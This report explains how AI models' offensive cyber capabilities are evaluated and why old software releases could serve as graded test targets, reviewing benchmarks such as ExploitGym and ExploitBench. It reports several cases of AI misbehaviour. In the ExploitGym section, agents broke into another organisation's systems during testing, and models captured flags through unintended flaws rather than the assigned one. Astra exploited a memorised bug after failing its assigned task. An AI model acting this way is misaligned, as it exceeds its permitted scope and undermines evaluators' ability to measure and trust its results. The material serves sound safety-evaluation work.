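# Old releases of real software as graded tests of dangerous AI capabilities

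## What is being tested, and why use old releases?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do something seriously harmful if it tried, or if someone asked it to. In cybersecurity, the harm is breaking into computer systems. Evaluators give the model a target (a program, a phone, a company network), a goal such as reading a protected file, and roughly the tools a human attacker would have, then check whether it reaches the goal. AI companies run these tests on their own models before release, and governments run them too. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, covers a joint test of a Chinese model by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart.

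Companies use the results to help decide what they may build and release. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines capability levels in advance and sets requirements for each. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development. Because the concern is what a determined attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI aims to test a version that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available. It still treats the score as a lower bound of the model's capability.

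### The vocabulary, using a photo app

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. For example, the programmer of a phone's photo app might assume that the size written at the top of a picture file is always correct. A file with a false size could then make the app write data into memory that it should leave alone. A picture that uses this flaw to take control of the app is an exploit. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of work, and many flaws do no more than crash a program.

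The flaw is a zero-day as long as the app's maintainers do not know about it, because they have had zero days to fix it. Once somebody discloses it or the maintainers release a corrected version (a patch), it becomes an N-day, where N is the number of days since then. An N-day remains dangerous on every phone whose owner has not updated the app.

A mitigation makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. The phone may run the photo app in a sandbox, so an attacker who controls the app still cannot read the owner's messages. It may also place the app's data at random addresses in memory, so the attacker first has to work out where the data is. A hardened system has many such defences switched on.

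The remaining terms describe the evaluator's setup. A pinned build is a copy of the software fixed at one version, such as the photo app of March 2019, so that every model is tested on the same target. The toolchain is the compiler that turns source code into a running program, together with the libraries and operating system around it. Compilers and operating systems add their own mitigations, so the 2019 code may be a harder target when an evaluator builds it with today's tools. A period toolchain is the one in use when the release came out. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. If the photo app's flaw became public before that date, the model may have read about it, and memory may inflate its score, which evaluators call contamination.

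### The threshold

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is the most explicit statement of what evaluators are trying to detect. A model meets it if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also meets the threshold if, given only a goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) repeats this 2025 wording almost unchanged.

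"Zero-day" excludes attacks on flaws that somebody has already disclosed, and "real-world" excludes puzzles. "Hardened" reflects the kind of harm OpenAI's framework covers. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it must be harm that people could not already cause with existing tools. Criminals already break into poorly maintained systems without AI, but a lone actor able to break into well-defended military or industrial systems would be new, and that is the catastrophe OpenAI describes. Softer targets fall under the High threshold, which a model can meet by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets".

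When the framework came out, the online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the Critical level sounded "extremely high". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could no longer rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, and two days later released it as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that reaching Critical means the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step".

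The evidence for that verdict is strong but not entirely consistent. In the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI describes expert-supervised tests in which Astra found zero-days in a widely used browser and in a hardened operating-system kernel and built working attacks on both. In results included in the same document, Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, saw Astra find zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and no solution to any of its hardest, "Elite" challenges. OpenAI gave the model web access and up to 64 subagents (copies working under its direction), while Irregular's sandboxes had no public internet. Even allowing for these differences, two expert teams got different results on the kind of target specified in the threshold, and how many systems count as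 "many" is still a matter of judgement.

The wording may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, though OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still has a section on evaluations for the Critical cybersecurity level.

### Too easy or too hard

Expert-led attacks match the wording of the threshold most closely, but they take skilled supervision and many hours of running time, and each yields only one or two results. For regular tracking, OpenAI relies on automated tests, which are proxies for the real danger but practical to run on every model. These tests stop distinguishing between models at the bottom and top of the scale.

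Easy tests can saturate within months, meaning that models score so high that the tests no longer distinguish between them. Capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) are purpose-built security puzzles that a player solves by recovering a hidden string. On one CTF exercise, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal CTF set because it was saturated, and Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, one of the public benchmarks that replaced it. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*) that his firm's AI agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

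A saturated test is still useful for confirming that a model has reached a given level, catching regressions, and comparing smaller models, according to *FrontierCyber*, Irregular's announcement of a benchmark built on real systems. But evaluators can no longer use it to measure how far the strongest models exceed its ceiling.

When a test is so hard that a model fails every attempt, evaluators cannot tell how far the model is from passing. AISI ran into this with Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had been through a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI uses as its baseline for Astra, failed every attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra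 models solved the range in every run they completed. Evaluators could not have predicted this from Sol's failures alone. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

The jump may look somewhat cleaner than it was. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These caveats don't make Sol's score of zero any more useful as a warning.

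A score of zero after a few attempts is poor evidence of how capable a model is. Suppose one model would break a target once in 20 attempts on average and another once in 2,000, and each gets ten attempts. The first fails all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, about 60%, and the second with probability 0.9995¹⁰, about 99.5%. Ten failures is the most likely result for both, although the first model is a hundred times as likely to succeed on each attempt. After *n* failures in a row, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below roughly 3/*n*, so getting that bound under 1% takes about 300 runs.

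Evaluators learn most from tasks that an AI model passes about half the time. In a standard statistical model of test questions, the information one attempt gives about ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%, so one attempt at a task the AI passes half the time gives about as much information as 25 attempts at a task it almost always fails or passes.

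Evaluators can also look for a signal near the top in other ways. They can have a model search current software and count the zero-days it finds. Irregular accepts such finds as strong evidence of capability but not as a benchmark, since the results depend on the choice of system, the timing, the tools and luck, and nobody can reuse a find as a clean test once it is public. Evaluators can also give partial credit. Irregular's staff place markers inside a target, such as an app with a distinctive name, and can tell how far a failed attack got if it reached a marker.

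### Old releases as steps

Old releases are another source of tasks of middling difficulty. Suppose a model fails every time against the latest version of a browser. The evaluators could then try last year's version, then one from three years earlier, each built with the toolchain of its time, until they reach one the model can break. The newest release it breaks indicates how close it is to breaking the current one. If the next model breaks a newer release, the evaluators have seen progress before any model breaks the current version.

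Something like this happened by accident in OpenAI's browser test. OpenAI reports that Astra produced its first working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the build they had supplied lacked some of the mitigations in the public product. They asked the model to adapt its attack to the official stable release, which took a further 12 hours. One case proves little, and the weaker build was missing defences and was not an old release. But it did serve as an intermediate step, and the extra hours give a rough measure of how much more work the model needed to attack the public product.

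Old releases are appealing largely for practical reasons. The code is real, with the size and mess of software that people depended on, so nobody has to invent flaws and plant them. The versions already exist, often with the full history of changes between them. The hardest test uses the system of concern itself, such as a browser. With a series of puzzles, somebody would still have to argue that solving the hardest one is evidence of what an AI could do to a browser.

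Old releases also make a model's failures easier to interpret, because later patches show that the software had flaws. With current software, evaluators do not know whether there is a way in that anyone could find. But the patches for old releases are public, so a model may have trained on them.

Evaluators also have to choose whether to name a known flaw and ask for an exploit, or name no flaw and let the model find its own way in. Irregular's benchmark includes some pinned builds with known flaws, which Irregular separates from challenges on up-to-date systems because the two measure different things. The Critical threshold covers both finding and exploiting flaws, so a series in which the evaluators always supply the flaw doesn't test whether a model can find one.

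### What a series of rungs needs

Call each target in such a series a rung. For the series to measure distance, it needs four properties.

The first is order, meaning that higher rungs must be harder. If *p*(*r*) is the chance that a given model breaks rung *r*, then *p* should fall as *r* rises, and this should hold for different models. Release dates order the rungs by time, but whether later releases are harder to break has to be tested, since a new version can bring new flaws as well as new defences.

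The second is spacing. If a model almost always breaks one release and almost never breaks the next, the evaluators have the same problem they had with Zero Energy, a jump with no intermediate results. Releases a month apart could be nearly identical, while one major new mitigation could open a gap that evaluators can't fill by choosing other versions, because the maintainers never shipped anything in between.

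Stability means that a rung is as hard next year as it is today. Pinning a build fixes the code, but public knowledge about it keeps growing. Irregular warns that an attack which once took elite skill can become routine when the techniques and tools are public. For that reason, it will not compare a June run of one model with a September run of another, even on identical targets. Hardening can make current software more difficult to attack again, but a pinned old release gets no new defences, so its difficulty can only fall, and a later model may look stronger than it is.

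The last requirement is relevance, meaning that success on the lower rungs has to be evidence about success on the higher ones. A set of crosswords could be well ordered, evenly spaced and perfectly stable without being useful for predicting attacks on a browser. Old releases are much more relevant because they share most of their design, and often much of their code, with the current target. That relevance could be lost if the kind of work involved changes. For example, if a model gets into the older versions by a route that the maintainers have since closed altogether, its success there shows skill at something the current version no longer allows.

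## Which published evaluations already use past versions of real software?

Several public test suites already use past versions of real software to evaluate AI models. Their builders generally pick a flaw that the maintainers have since fixed and use the code from before the fix. Comparing it with the fixed version helps them check whether a model's attack depends on that flaw.

The five most relevant suites are CyberGym, CyberGym-E2E, SEC-bench Pro, ExploitGym and ExploitBench. CyberGym and SEC-bench Pro count a crash as success. ExploitGym requires a complete attack, and ExploitBench gives marks for the stages in between.

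### Making the software crash

CyberGym is the largest of the five, with 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects. They come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by fuzzing, which means automatically feeding them enormous numbers of odd inputs and recording the ones that break something. CyberGym gives the model the old source code and a written description of the flaw. The model has to write an input that triggers the flaw, and a program grades the attempt by checking whether the software crashed. CyberGym-E2E, a related suite, has 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects.

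Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, regard a crash as a low bar because a fuzzer can produce one without understanding the code, while turning a crash into control of the program takes a separate and much rarer skill. Models have quickly become good at producing crashes. Lee and Brumley report that the best early result on CyberGym was 20%. By June 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber had reached 85.6%, Claude Mythos 5 83.8% and GPT-5.5 81.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

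Tests this close to saturation confused the debate about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the tests barely showed how much better the model was than GPT-5.5 at building exploits.

SEC-bench Pro is smaller and has harder targets. It contains 183 vulnerabilities in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and a later version adds Linux tasks. OpenAI uses it to test whether models can discover vulnerabilities. SEC-bench, the parent suite, has three settings: the model gets the code alone, the code and a description of the vulnerability, or the code, the description and a crash report. Its public scores come from the third setting.

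The grader for SEC-bench Pro runs the model's input on three builds: the vulnerable one, one with the target flaw patched, and the latest version of the engine. An input that crashes the vulnerable build but not the patched one has probably hit the right flaw. The grader also has to trace the crash to the right source files. OpenAI found that the public version of the grader was too inaccurate at this, which limited how high models could score. It added an AI agent that reviews the model's work and checks whether repairing those files makes the input harmless. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 85.4% for Astra and 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

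Other researchers have built similar but smaller suites. BountyBench has 40 tasks based on flaws that companies paid rewards for, and it grades detecting, exploiting and patching each flaw separately. CVE-Bench covers vulnerabilities in web applications. Patch-to-PoC uses old flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, and the models it tested could use 56% of them to crash the kernel.

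### ExploitGym: from a crash to a working attack

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, begin where CyberGym ends. They hand the model an input that already triggers the flaw and ask it to develop that input into an attack that runs code without permission. The suite has 898 tasks:

- 520 in 161 ordinary open-source projects, such as the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Most of these flaws come from CyberGym's collection.
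- 185 in V8, from the public issue tracker of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.
- 193 in the Linux kernel, from Google's kernelCTF programme, which collects working exploits, and from syzbot, an automated kernel tester.

The model also receives the source code, the build scripts, the compiled program and a description of the flaw. The model does not normally receive the patch, because a real attacker might not have it.

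Each target holds a newly generated hidden flag that the model can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. If the model captures the flag, a second AI agent reads the whole record of the attempt. The attempt succeeds only if this agent judges that the attack used the assigned flaw and not some other route, such as an easier flaw in the same program or an already published exploit.

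This second check lowers the scores substantially. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic report by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), states that Mythos Preview captured the flag in 226 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 36 and 15. An old version of a program contains every flaw that nobody had fixed by then, and models often exploit a flaw other than the intended one.

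Evaluators can also switch some defences on and off. In ordinary programs, they can randomise the memory layout and add a check that detects one common kind of memory corruption. V8 has its own sandbox, an isolated region of memory meant to limit the damage when an attacker corrupts a JavaScript object. Wang and colleagues ran their main comparison with these optional defences off and a two-hour limit. GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks in that setting, and no other model except Mythos Preview solved more than 54. Success rates fell substantially when the researchers turned the defences on, although some attacks still worked.

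That changes the difficulty while keeping the same code and the same flaw. Moving to an older release changes the code, the flaws and the defences at once, so it is harder to tell what made the target easier.

By September 2026 OpenAI was using a revised version with 869 tasks: 502 in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the kernel. This version runs entirely offline and does not let the model install extra software, which makes cheating and escape harder. Earlier that year, in the Hugging Face incident, agents running ExploitGym had broken into another organisation's systems, according to OpenAI.

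Astra solved 42.4% of the revised suite and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 30.3%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the May results, because OpenAI limited tokens (the chunks of text a model produces) and set no time limit. But when Astra came out, there was clearly still room for higher scores on ExploitGym, unlike on ExploitBench.

### ExploitBench: marks for partial progress

ExploitBench covers only V8 and has only 41 tasks, one per bug. Lee and Brumley chose V8 because it is very widely used and unusually well defended. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a given bug in the V8 version then in use, even if the bug is already public.

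The model gets more help than in ExploitGym. It receives the source code from just before the patch, the patch itself, a short description of the bug, several builds of both the vulnerable and the fixed versions, and the usual debugging tools. It does not receive an input that triggers the bug, although the patch sometimes includes a test that triggers it. Each attempt runs with the V8 sandbox on and lasts up to 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limit turns because a limit on time or money would penalise models whose providers are slow or expensive.

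The grader looks for 16 capabilities, which Lee and Brumley arrange in five tiers. Tier 1 is the hardest.

| Tier | Capabilities | What the model has to show | How the grader checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Its input reaches the code that the patch changed | Records which code ran |
| 4 | 3 | Its input triggers the bug | Compares the vulnerable and fixed builds |
| 3 | 4 | It can manipulate memory inside the V8 sandbox | Sets random challenges inside the sandbox |
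| 2 | 5 | It can find and manipulate memory outside the sandbox | Sets random challenges outside the sandbox |
| 1 | 2 | It controls what the program does next and can run its own code | Asks for an action that only such control makes possible |

Programs grade every submission, with no human or AI judge. For the upper three tiers, the grader runs each submission three times, with different memory layouts and fresh random values, and gives credit only if the attack works every time. A model that copies a memory address from one run or from an old write-up therefore earns no credit. Lee and Brumley counted 429 submissions with fixed addresses, and none earned credit.

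Partial marks can distinguish between models that all fail the full task. Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models in their main setting, and none managed to run its own code on any bug, so all eight would have scored zero on a pass/fail test. The tiers showed differences between them: Gemini 3.1 Pro reached tier 3 on 16 bugs, GPT-5.5 on 13, Claude Opus 4.7 on 12 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never got past tier 4. GPT-5.5 also gained control of the program on one bug, one step short of running its own code.

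The tiers that Lee and Brumley call a ladder are stages of a single attack on a single build, so they measure how far a model gets with one bug. A series of old releases would have a different build at each rung. An evaluation could combine the two by giving marks for partial progress on every release.

The grader can miss an exploit that uses a different bug from the one assigned. Lee and Brumley say that it needs no separate judge to rule out attacks through an unrelated shortcut, because its checks are "aligned by design". But in OpenAI's test of Astra, the model failed to build a working exploit for its assigned bug, CVE-2023-6702, and then ran its own code through another old V8 bug it knew from memory, CVE-2024-0517. ExploitGym uses a judge to reject this kind of result.

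ExploitBench goes back only a few years. Its bugs have CVE numbers, the standard public labels for vulnerabilities, which include a year and here range from 2023 to 2026. Lee and Brumley's paper is therefore slightly wrong to date all 41 reports to 2024 or later, a claim Epoch AI repeats. OpenAI and Cheng and colleagues both discuss CVE-2023-6702 as one of the suite's bugs, and Lee and Brumley describe it themselves in *Real exploitation is a ladder*, on the suite's own website.

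### How quickly models used up ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench in May 2026. In the main setting, Mythos Preview used 18 of the 41 bugs to run its own code. In another setting, the test software sent the model reminders, for example to keep going when it stopped early. Across both settings, Mythos Preview succeeded on 21 bugs. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 2, both times using Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents.

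These totals depend on the setup as well as the model. With reminders, GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 on 22 bugs instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it on only 8 instead of 16, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. Mythos Preview did slightly worse on the top tier with reminders, running its own code on 16 bugs.

The accounts also differ on who ran the tests. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic was not involved in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues say that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and sent the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. This difference should have little effect on the scores, since the marking is automatic and Lee and Brumley had the transcripts.

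Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was much clearer on this suite than on the crash tests. But the suite was useful for testing the strongest models for less than four months. On 1 September, OpenAI announced Astra's perfect score, which the model reached even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

The published percentages are calculated in two different ways. The early public leaderboard averaged the capabilities a model showed across its attempts, which gave Mythos Preview 68% in the main setting. OpenAI scores each bug on everything the model showed across five attempts, and gives full marks if the model ran its own code in any of them. This method gives higher scores to a model that succeeds only occasionally. Running code is one of the 16 capabilities, so Astra could reach a total of 100% only by doing it at least once on every bug. Measured by the number of bugs on which a model ran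 its own code, the best result rose from 21 of 41 in May to 41 of 41 in September.

Scores between those dates suggest that the rise did not happen in one jump. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 78.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 70%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports an average of 11.80 out of 16 capabilities per attempt, or about 74%. That figure uses the stricter measure, so it does not show that Mythos 5.1 was behind Sol.

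Astra's perfect score probably overstates its ability to exploit an unfamiliar bug, as the case of CVE-2023-6702 suggests. OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated the result, and it built a replacement from 20 serious V8 bugs disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on these. Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits on run length. Some of the bugs may be impossible to turn into a full attack under the rules, so nobody knows the maximum possible score.

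### Choosing a bug or choosing a release

All five suites test models on old code, but each task starts from a chosen bug, which determines the software version. A graded test built from old releases would instead start from a version, such as Chrome from March 2022, and accept any successful attack on it.

The difference affects what counts as success. ExploitGym gave Mythos Preview no credit for the 69 tasks in which it captured the flag by an unintended route, which is sensible for a test of whether it can exploit a particular flaw. In a test of whether it can break that version of the program, those captures would also count, raising the total by more than two-fifths. Counting success by any route is also closer to what OpenAI's Critical threshold describes.

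ExploitBench and ExploitGym build V8 from a snapshot of its source code and run it in a small standalone program. OpenAI points out that ExploitBench's target is not a full browser. An attacker who runs code inside V8 may still have to get past the browser's other defences, so exploiting one of these builds shows less capability than exploiting Chrome from the same date.

ExploitGym also deliberately excludes older versions. It includes only V8 issues from after the V8 sandbox became a default feature in 2024, so that turning the sandbox on would be a fair test. This makes the tasks easier to compare, but it removes the less protected versions that would be natural easier levels in a series of releases.

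The suites report a score for the whole collection of bugs, sometimes broken down by type of software. A model that broke every 2024 build and no 2026 build could get the same score as a model with the opposite results, although the second model would be much more worrying.

The ExploitBench website lists a result for every bug. Each build comes from just before the fix, so the year in a bug's CVE number gives the build's approximate date. Across both settings, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 14 of the 19 bugs with CVE numbers from 2023 or 2024, but on only 4 of the 16 from 2025 or 2026. It also succeeded on three of the six bugs without a CVE number.

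A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but it has several possible explanations. V8 may have become harder to attack. People have also had longer to publish write-ups of the older bugs, which the model may have seen in training, and more of those bugs may already have been exploited. The type of bug is a less likely cause, because Lee and Brumley found that it mattered a great deal for the weaker models but much less for Mythos Preview. Most importantly, each build comes with its own bug, so the comparison can't separate the age of the software from the difficulty of the bug.

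OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench comes closer to using a real series of releases. Its 20 bugs are spread over 13 stable releases of Chrome, and the model has to attack official Chrome builds as well as V8. But all the bugs come from a three-month period, so the releases are probably too similar to make useful steps in a graded test. OpenAI also assigns the bug in each task and publishes one overall score, with no breakdown by release.

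Irregular's FrontierCyber uses pinned builds, and Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 lists a test called Firefox 147, named after a single version of the browser. Neither includes a series of releases.

We found no published evaluation that runs models against successive releases of one product, in date order, and reports a score for each release. We may have missed one, and AI companies and governments do not publish all their tests.

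## What does it take to rebuild an old release faithfully?

To test a model on a series of successive releases, an evaluator would need a working copy of each, which takes more than the source code. The compiler, libraries and operating system also matter, because each can determine whether an attacker can exploit a flaw. A 2016 release built with today's tools would often have defences that its original users lacked. The old releases could then be too close in difficulty to the current one, and the evaluator would underestimate how easily a model would have broken the original release.

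### How one default changed the target

Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, is a well-documented example. Many attacks on memory flaws depend on knowing where the program's own code is in memory. Linux can load that code at a random address each time the program starts, but only if the compiler has produced a position-independent executable (PIE), which can run correctly from any address. Otherwise the code is at the same address in every copy of the program, and an attacker can look it up in advance.

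Ubuntu 16.04, from April 2016, did not compile programs as position-independent executables (PIE) by default, as Arnold (2017) confirmed in *Position-independent code and Ubuntu 16.10*. The next version, 16.10, made PIE the default on 64-bit PCs and two other types of processor, and 17.10 extended it to the rest, according to Ubuntu's *Default compiler and linker flags*. Ubuntu's security team writes in *PIE* (2016) that the change "greatly increases the effectiveness" of random memory layouts. Debian, another version of Linux, lists the same change in its Debian 9 release notes.

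Suppose someone compiled the same program with default settings on Ubuntu 16.04 and 16.10 in late 2016. An attack that relied on a fixed code address could work against the 16.04 copy, but the attacker would also need a way to find the code's location in the 16.10 copy.

An evaluator has to check each program's build settings, because the release date alone doesn't show whether its users had a PIE version. PIE slows programs by 5–10% on some older types of processor, so Ubuntu at first reserved it for a small number of security-critical packages, which had the protection before 16.10. Google and Mozilla compile the official downloads of their browsers themselves, so a Linux distribution's defaults matter less for those browsers.

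Defaults have kept changing. Ubuntu 24.04 raised the level of FORTIFY_SOURCE, a feature that adds checks to common memory operations. Ubuntu points out that the new level also covers any program a user compiles with the standard compiler on that version, so a ten-year-old program would get the extra checks automatically. Ubuntu's *Noble Numbat Release Notes* claim that such hardening stops many undiscovered vulnerabilities, "rendering them unexploitable".

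Old code sometimes does not compile with new tools. In *Ubuntu 16.10*, a message to the Linux kernel's developers, Khan (2016) reported being unable to build the standard kernel after upgrading to that version. For several kinds of failure, the Ubuntu team advised turning PIE off for the package concerned. This lets the program compile but removes a protection. An evaluator who repairs an old build by trial and error could end up with a mixture of old and new defences that no user ever had.

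An evaluator cannot always add today's defences to old code. OpenAI notes that ExploitBench keeps the ordinary hardening of a release build only "where supported by the pinned V8 revision". The suite's 41 bugs may therefore be protected by somewhat different defences, which complicates combining them into one score. In a series of old releases, these differences would be historically accurate, because the people who ran those versions did not have the missing defences either.

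Build mistakes are easy to make even with current software. In OpenAI's browser test, the experts realised that their build lacked some production mitigations only after Astra had broken it. For a release several years old, there may be nobody left who remembers the production settings.

### How often can people revive old bugs?

Dataset builders have spent years trying to get old vulnerable software running again. They usually test whether a known input still crashes the program.

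In *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, Mu, Cuevas and colleagues (2018) had five experienced analysts try to reproduce 368 memory flaws in Linux software from public reports spanning 17 years. Using a single website as their source, the analysts reproduced between 4.5% and 43.8% of the flaws it covered, depending on the website. When they combined every available source and filled gaps with sensible defaults, they reproduced 54.9% of the whole set. Another 2,000 hours of debugging raised that to 95.9% and brought the total time for the whole effort to 3,600 hours.

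If a report did not name the operating system, the analysts' default was a version of Linux from the year of the report or slightly earlier, so that the program would have libraries of the right age. This seems to have worked well. Among the flaws that the analysts reproduced only after departing from their defaults, the operating system had been the problem in only four cases, compared with 43 for wrong installation options.

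The exceptions show that a correct version number may not be enough to identify the target, because a flaw can depend on details outside the program's main source code. Three flaws in coreutils, a set of basic Linux commands, existed only in a modification made by the distributor SUSE. The public report named a version of coreutils as vulnerable, but the same version on Ubuntu was not. Another flaw, in the programming language PHP, appeared only when PHP was compiled with an optional graphics library.

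Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026) automated much of this work in *ARVO* for bugs from OSS-Fuzz, the Google service that also supplied CyberGym's bugs. They had rebuilt 6,138 of 8,921 bugs by publication, but many of the rest were still waiting for computing time. A random sample of 100 bugs, on which they compared their system with OSS-Fuzz's own reproduction tool, is therefore a better guide to the success rate.

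| Separate components in the project | Rebuilt by ARVO | Rebuilt by the OSS-Fuzz tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 of 47 | 27 of 47 |
| 2–4 | 19 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| 5–10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| More than 10 | 12 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| All | 81 of 100 | 37 of 100 |

The OSS-Fuzz tool rolls the main project back to the right date but leaves the other components at their current versions. This often works for a self-contained program, but it failed on every sampled project with five or more components because the old code relied on how its libraries used to behave. The image software ImageMagick, for instance, depends on 15 separate components that change frequently. ARVO rolls all of them back along with the main project.

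Mei and colleagues then switched off parts of their system to see what each contributed. Without the matching base environment, which supplies the compiler and system tools, the number of rebuilt bugs fell from 81 to 50. Without matching versions of the other components, it fell to 46. Without either, it fell to 37, so more than half of the successes depended on these two parts.

Dead links were another obstacle, because old build scripts often download files while they run and projects move their code to new addresses. But the team had to replace only 53 missing resources for eight years of bugs, since many projects needed the same ones.

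Public records of which versions are vulnerable can also be wrong. Mei and colleagues found about 1,500 faulty entries among 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records. In one, the listed fix had changed only a README file, and the real fix came nearly two years later. More than 300 bugs that OSS-Fuzz listed as fixed still crashed the latest code. Evaluators who relied on such records could mistake a flaw that still exists in current software for an old one that had been fixed.

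### A crash does not prove that the difficulty is right

ARVO's 81% measures whether the flaw is present and the known input still reaches it, not whether the flaw is as hard to exploit as it was at the time. A program compiled with and without PIE could crash on the same input and pass the check both times, although an attacker would find the version without PIE much easier to take over. Mei and colleagues also did not require the new crash to match the type and memory address of the original, so some rebuilt bugs may not be exactly the bugs that were reported.

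The builds differ from anything that users ran. OSS-Fuzz compiles its targets with sanitizers, debugging tools that stop a program when they detect a memory error. Sanitizers help confirm that a bug exists, but they interrupt the program at the point where a real attack would continue. ARVO also packages its bugs in containers. A container can include libraries from 2016, but it uses the host machine's current kernel, which lays out the program's memory.

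Using the originally compiled programs would avoid some of these problems, because their compiler protections are already built in. Mei and colleagues used OSS-Fuzz's archived programs to check whether a bug they couldn't reproduce had ever been real. But they say such archives usually omit the build environment, and they would like projects to preserve it from the start. An evaluator who has only the compiled program still has to find a suitable operating system and cannot recompile the code to add a grader's checks.

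### Current agents do not run on old systems

Even a perfect reconstruction may be unusable if the AI agent cannot run in it. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) wanted agents to work in the same environment as the code, as they do for software engineers. But current agent software typically needs a version newer than 2.28 of GLIBC, the basic library most Linux programs rely on. Many of the historical bugs came from systems such as Ubuntu 16.04, where today's agents need extra work to run.

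The team therefore separated reconstruction from evaluation. They first rebuilt each vulnerable version and confirmed that the known input triggered the bug. They then moved the result to a newer operating system and checked that the input still triggered the bug in the vulnerable version but not in the patched one.

About 1,400 candidate bugs reached the rebuilding stage, and roughly 15% dropped out there. That rate is low, but some of the bugs came already packaged from ARVO and CyberGym, so other people had dealt with many of the difficult builds. In the next stage, an AI agent had to get each project's own tests running, and the number fell from about 1,200 to about 800, with compilation problems among the main reasons.

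Moving the bugs makes sense for CyberGym-E2E, where agents have to find a flaw, trigger a crash and write a patch, but it would be riskier in a test of complete attacks. Some compiler protections use routines inside GLIBC, as Ubuntu explains, so replacing the library can change the defences as well as the agent's working conditions. An alternative is to keep the agent and the target apart. In ExploitGym, for example, the model develops its attack in one place and runs it against a remote target. This setup would in principle let a current agent attack an old system.

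### The opposite choice: old bugs in new code

To build *Magma*, a benchmark for comparing fuzzers, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) took 118 real bugs that maintainers had fixed and put them back into what were then the latest versions of seven open-source programs. This method, which they call forward-porting, avoids the need to rebuild old releases.

Magma reinserts old bugs into up-to-date code for several reasons. All the other known bugs in that code are already fixed, and each reinserted bug comes with a small detector that records when an input reaches or triggers it. This makes it much clearer which bug a fuzzer has found. (ExploitGym needs an AI judge partly because this is less clear in old builds.) Magma also fits more bugs into each program, almost 17 on average, compared with one or two in earlier benchmarks that used old versions. Finally, its maintainers can move the bugs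 to newer code as the programs develop, which makes it harder to tune a fuzzer to a fixed set of targets.

Forward-porting a bug into newer code does not reproduce the old release. A forward-ported bug from 2016 sits among checks that programmers added later, in a program that no user ever installed. A successful attack on it shows that a tool can exploit the bug in newer code, but not that the tool could have broken the version people ran in 2016. However, forward-porting can hold the bug constant while the software around it changes, which ExploitBench's comparison of older and newer bugs could not do.

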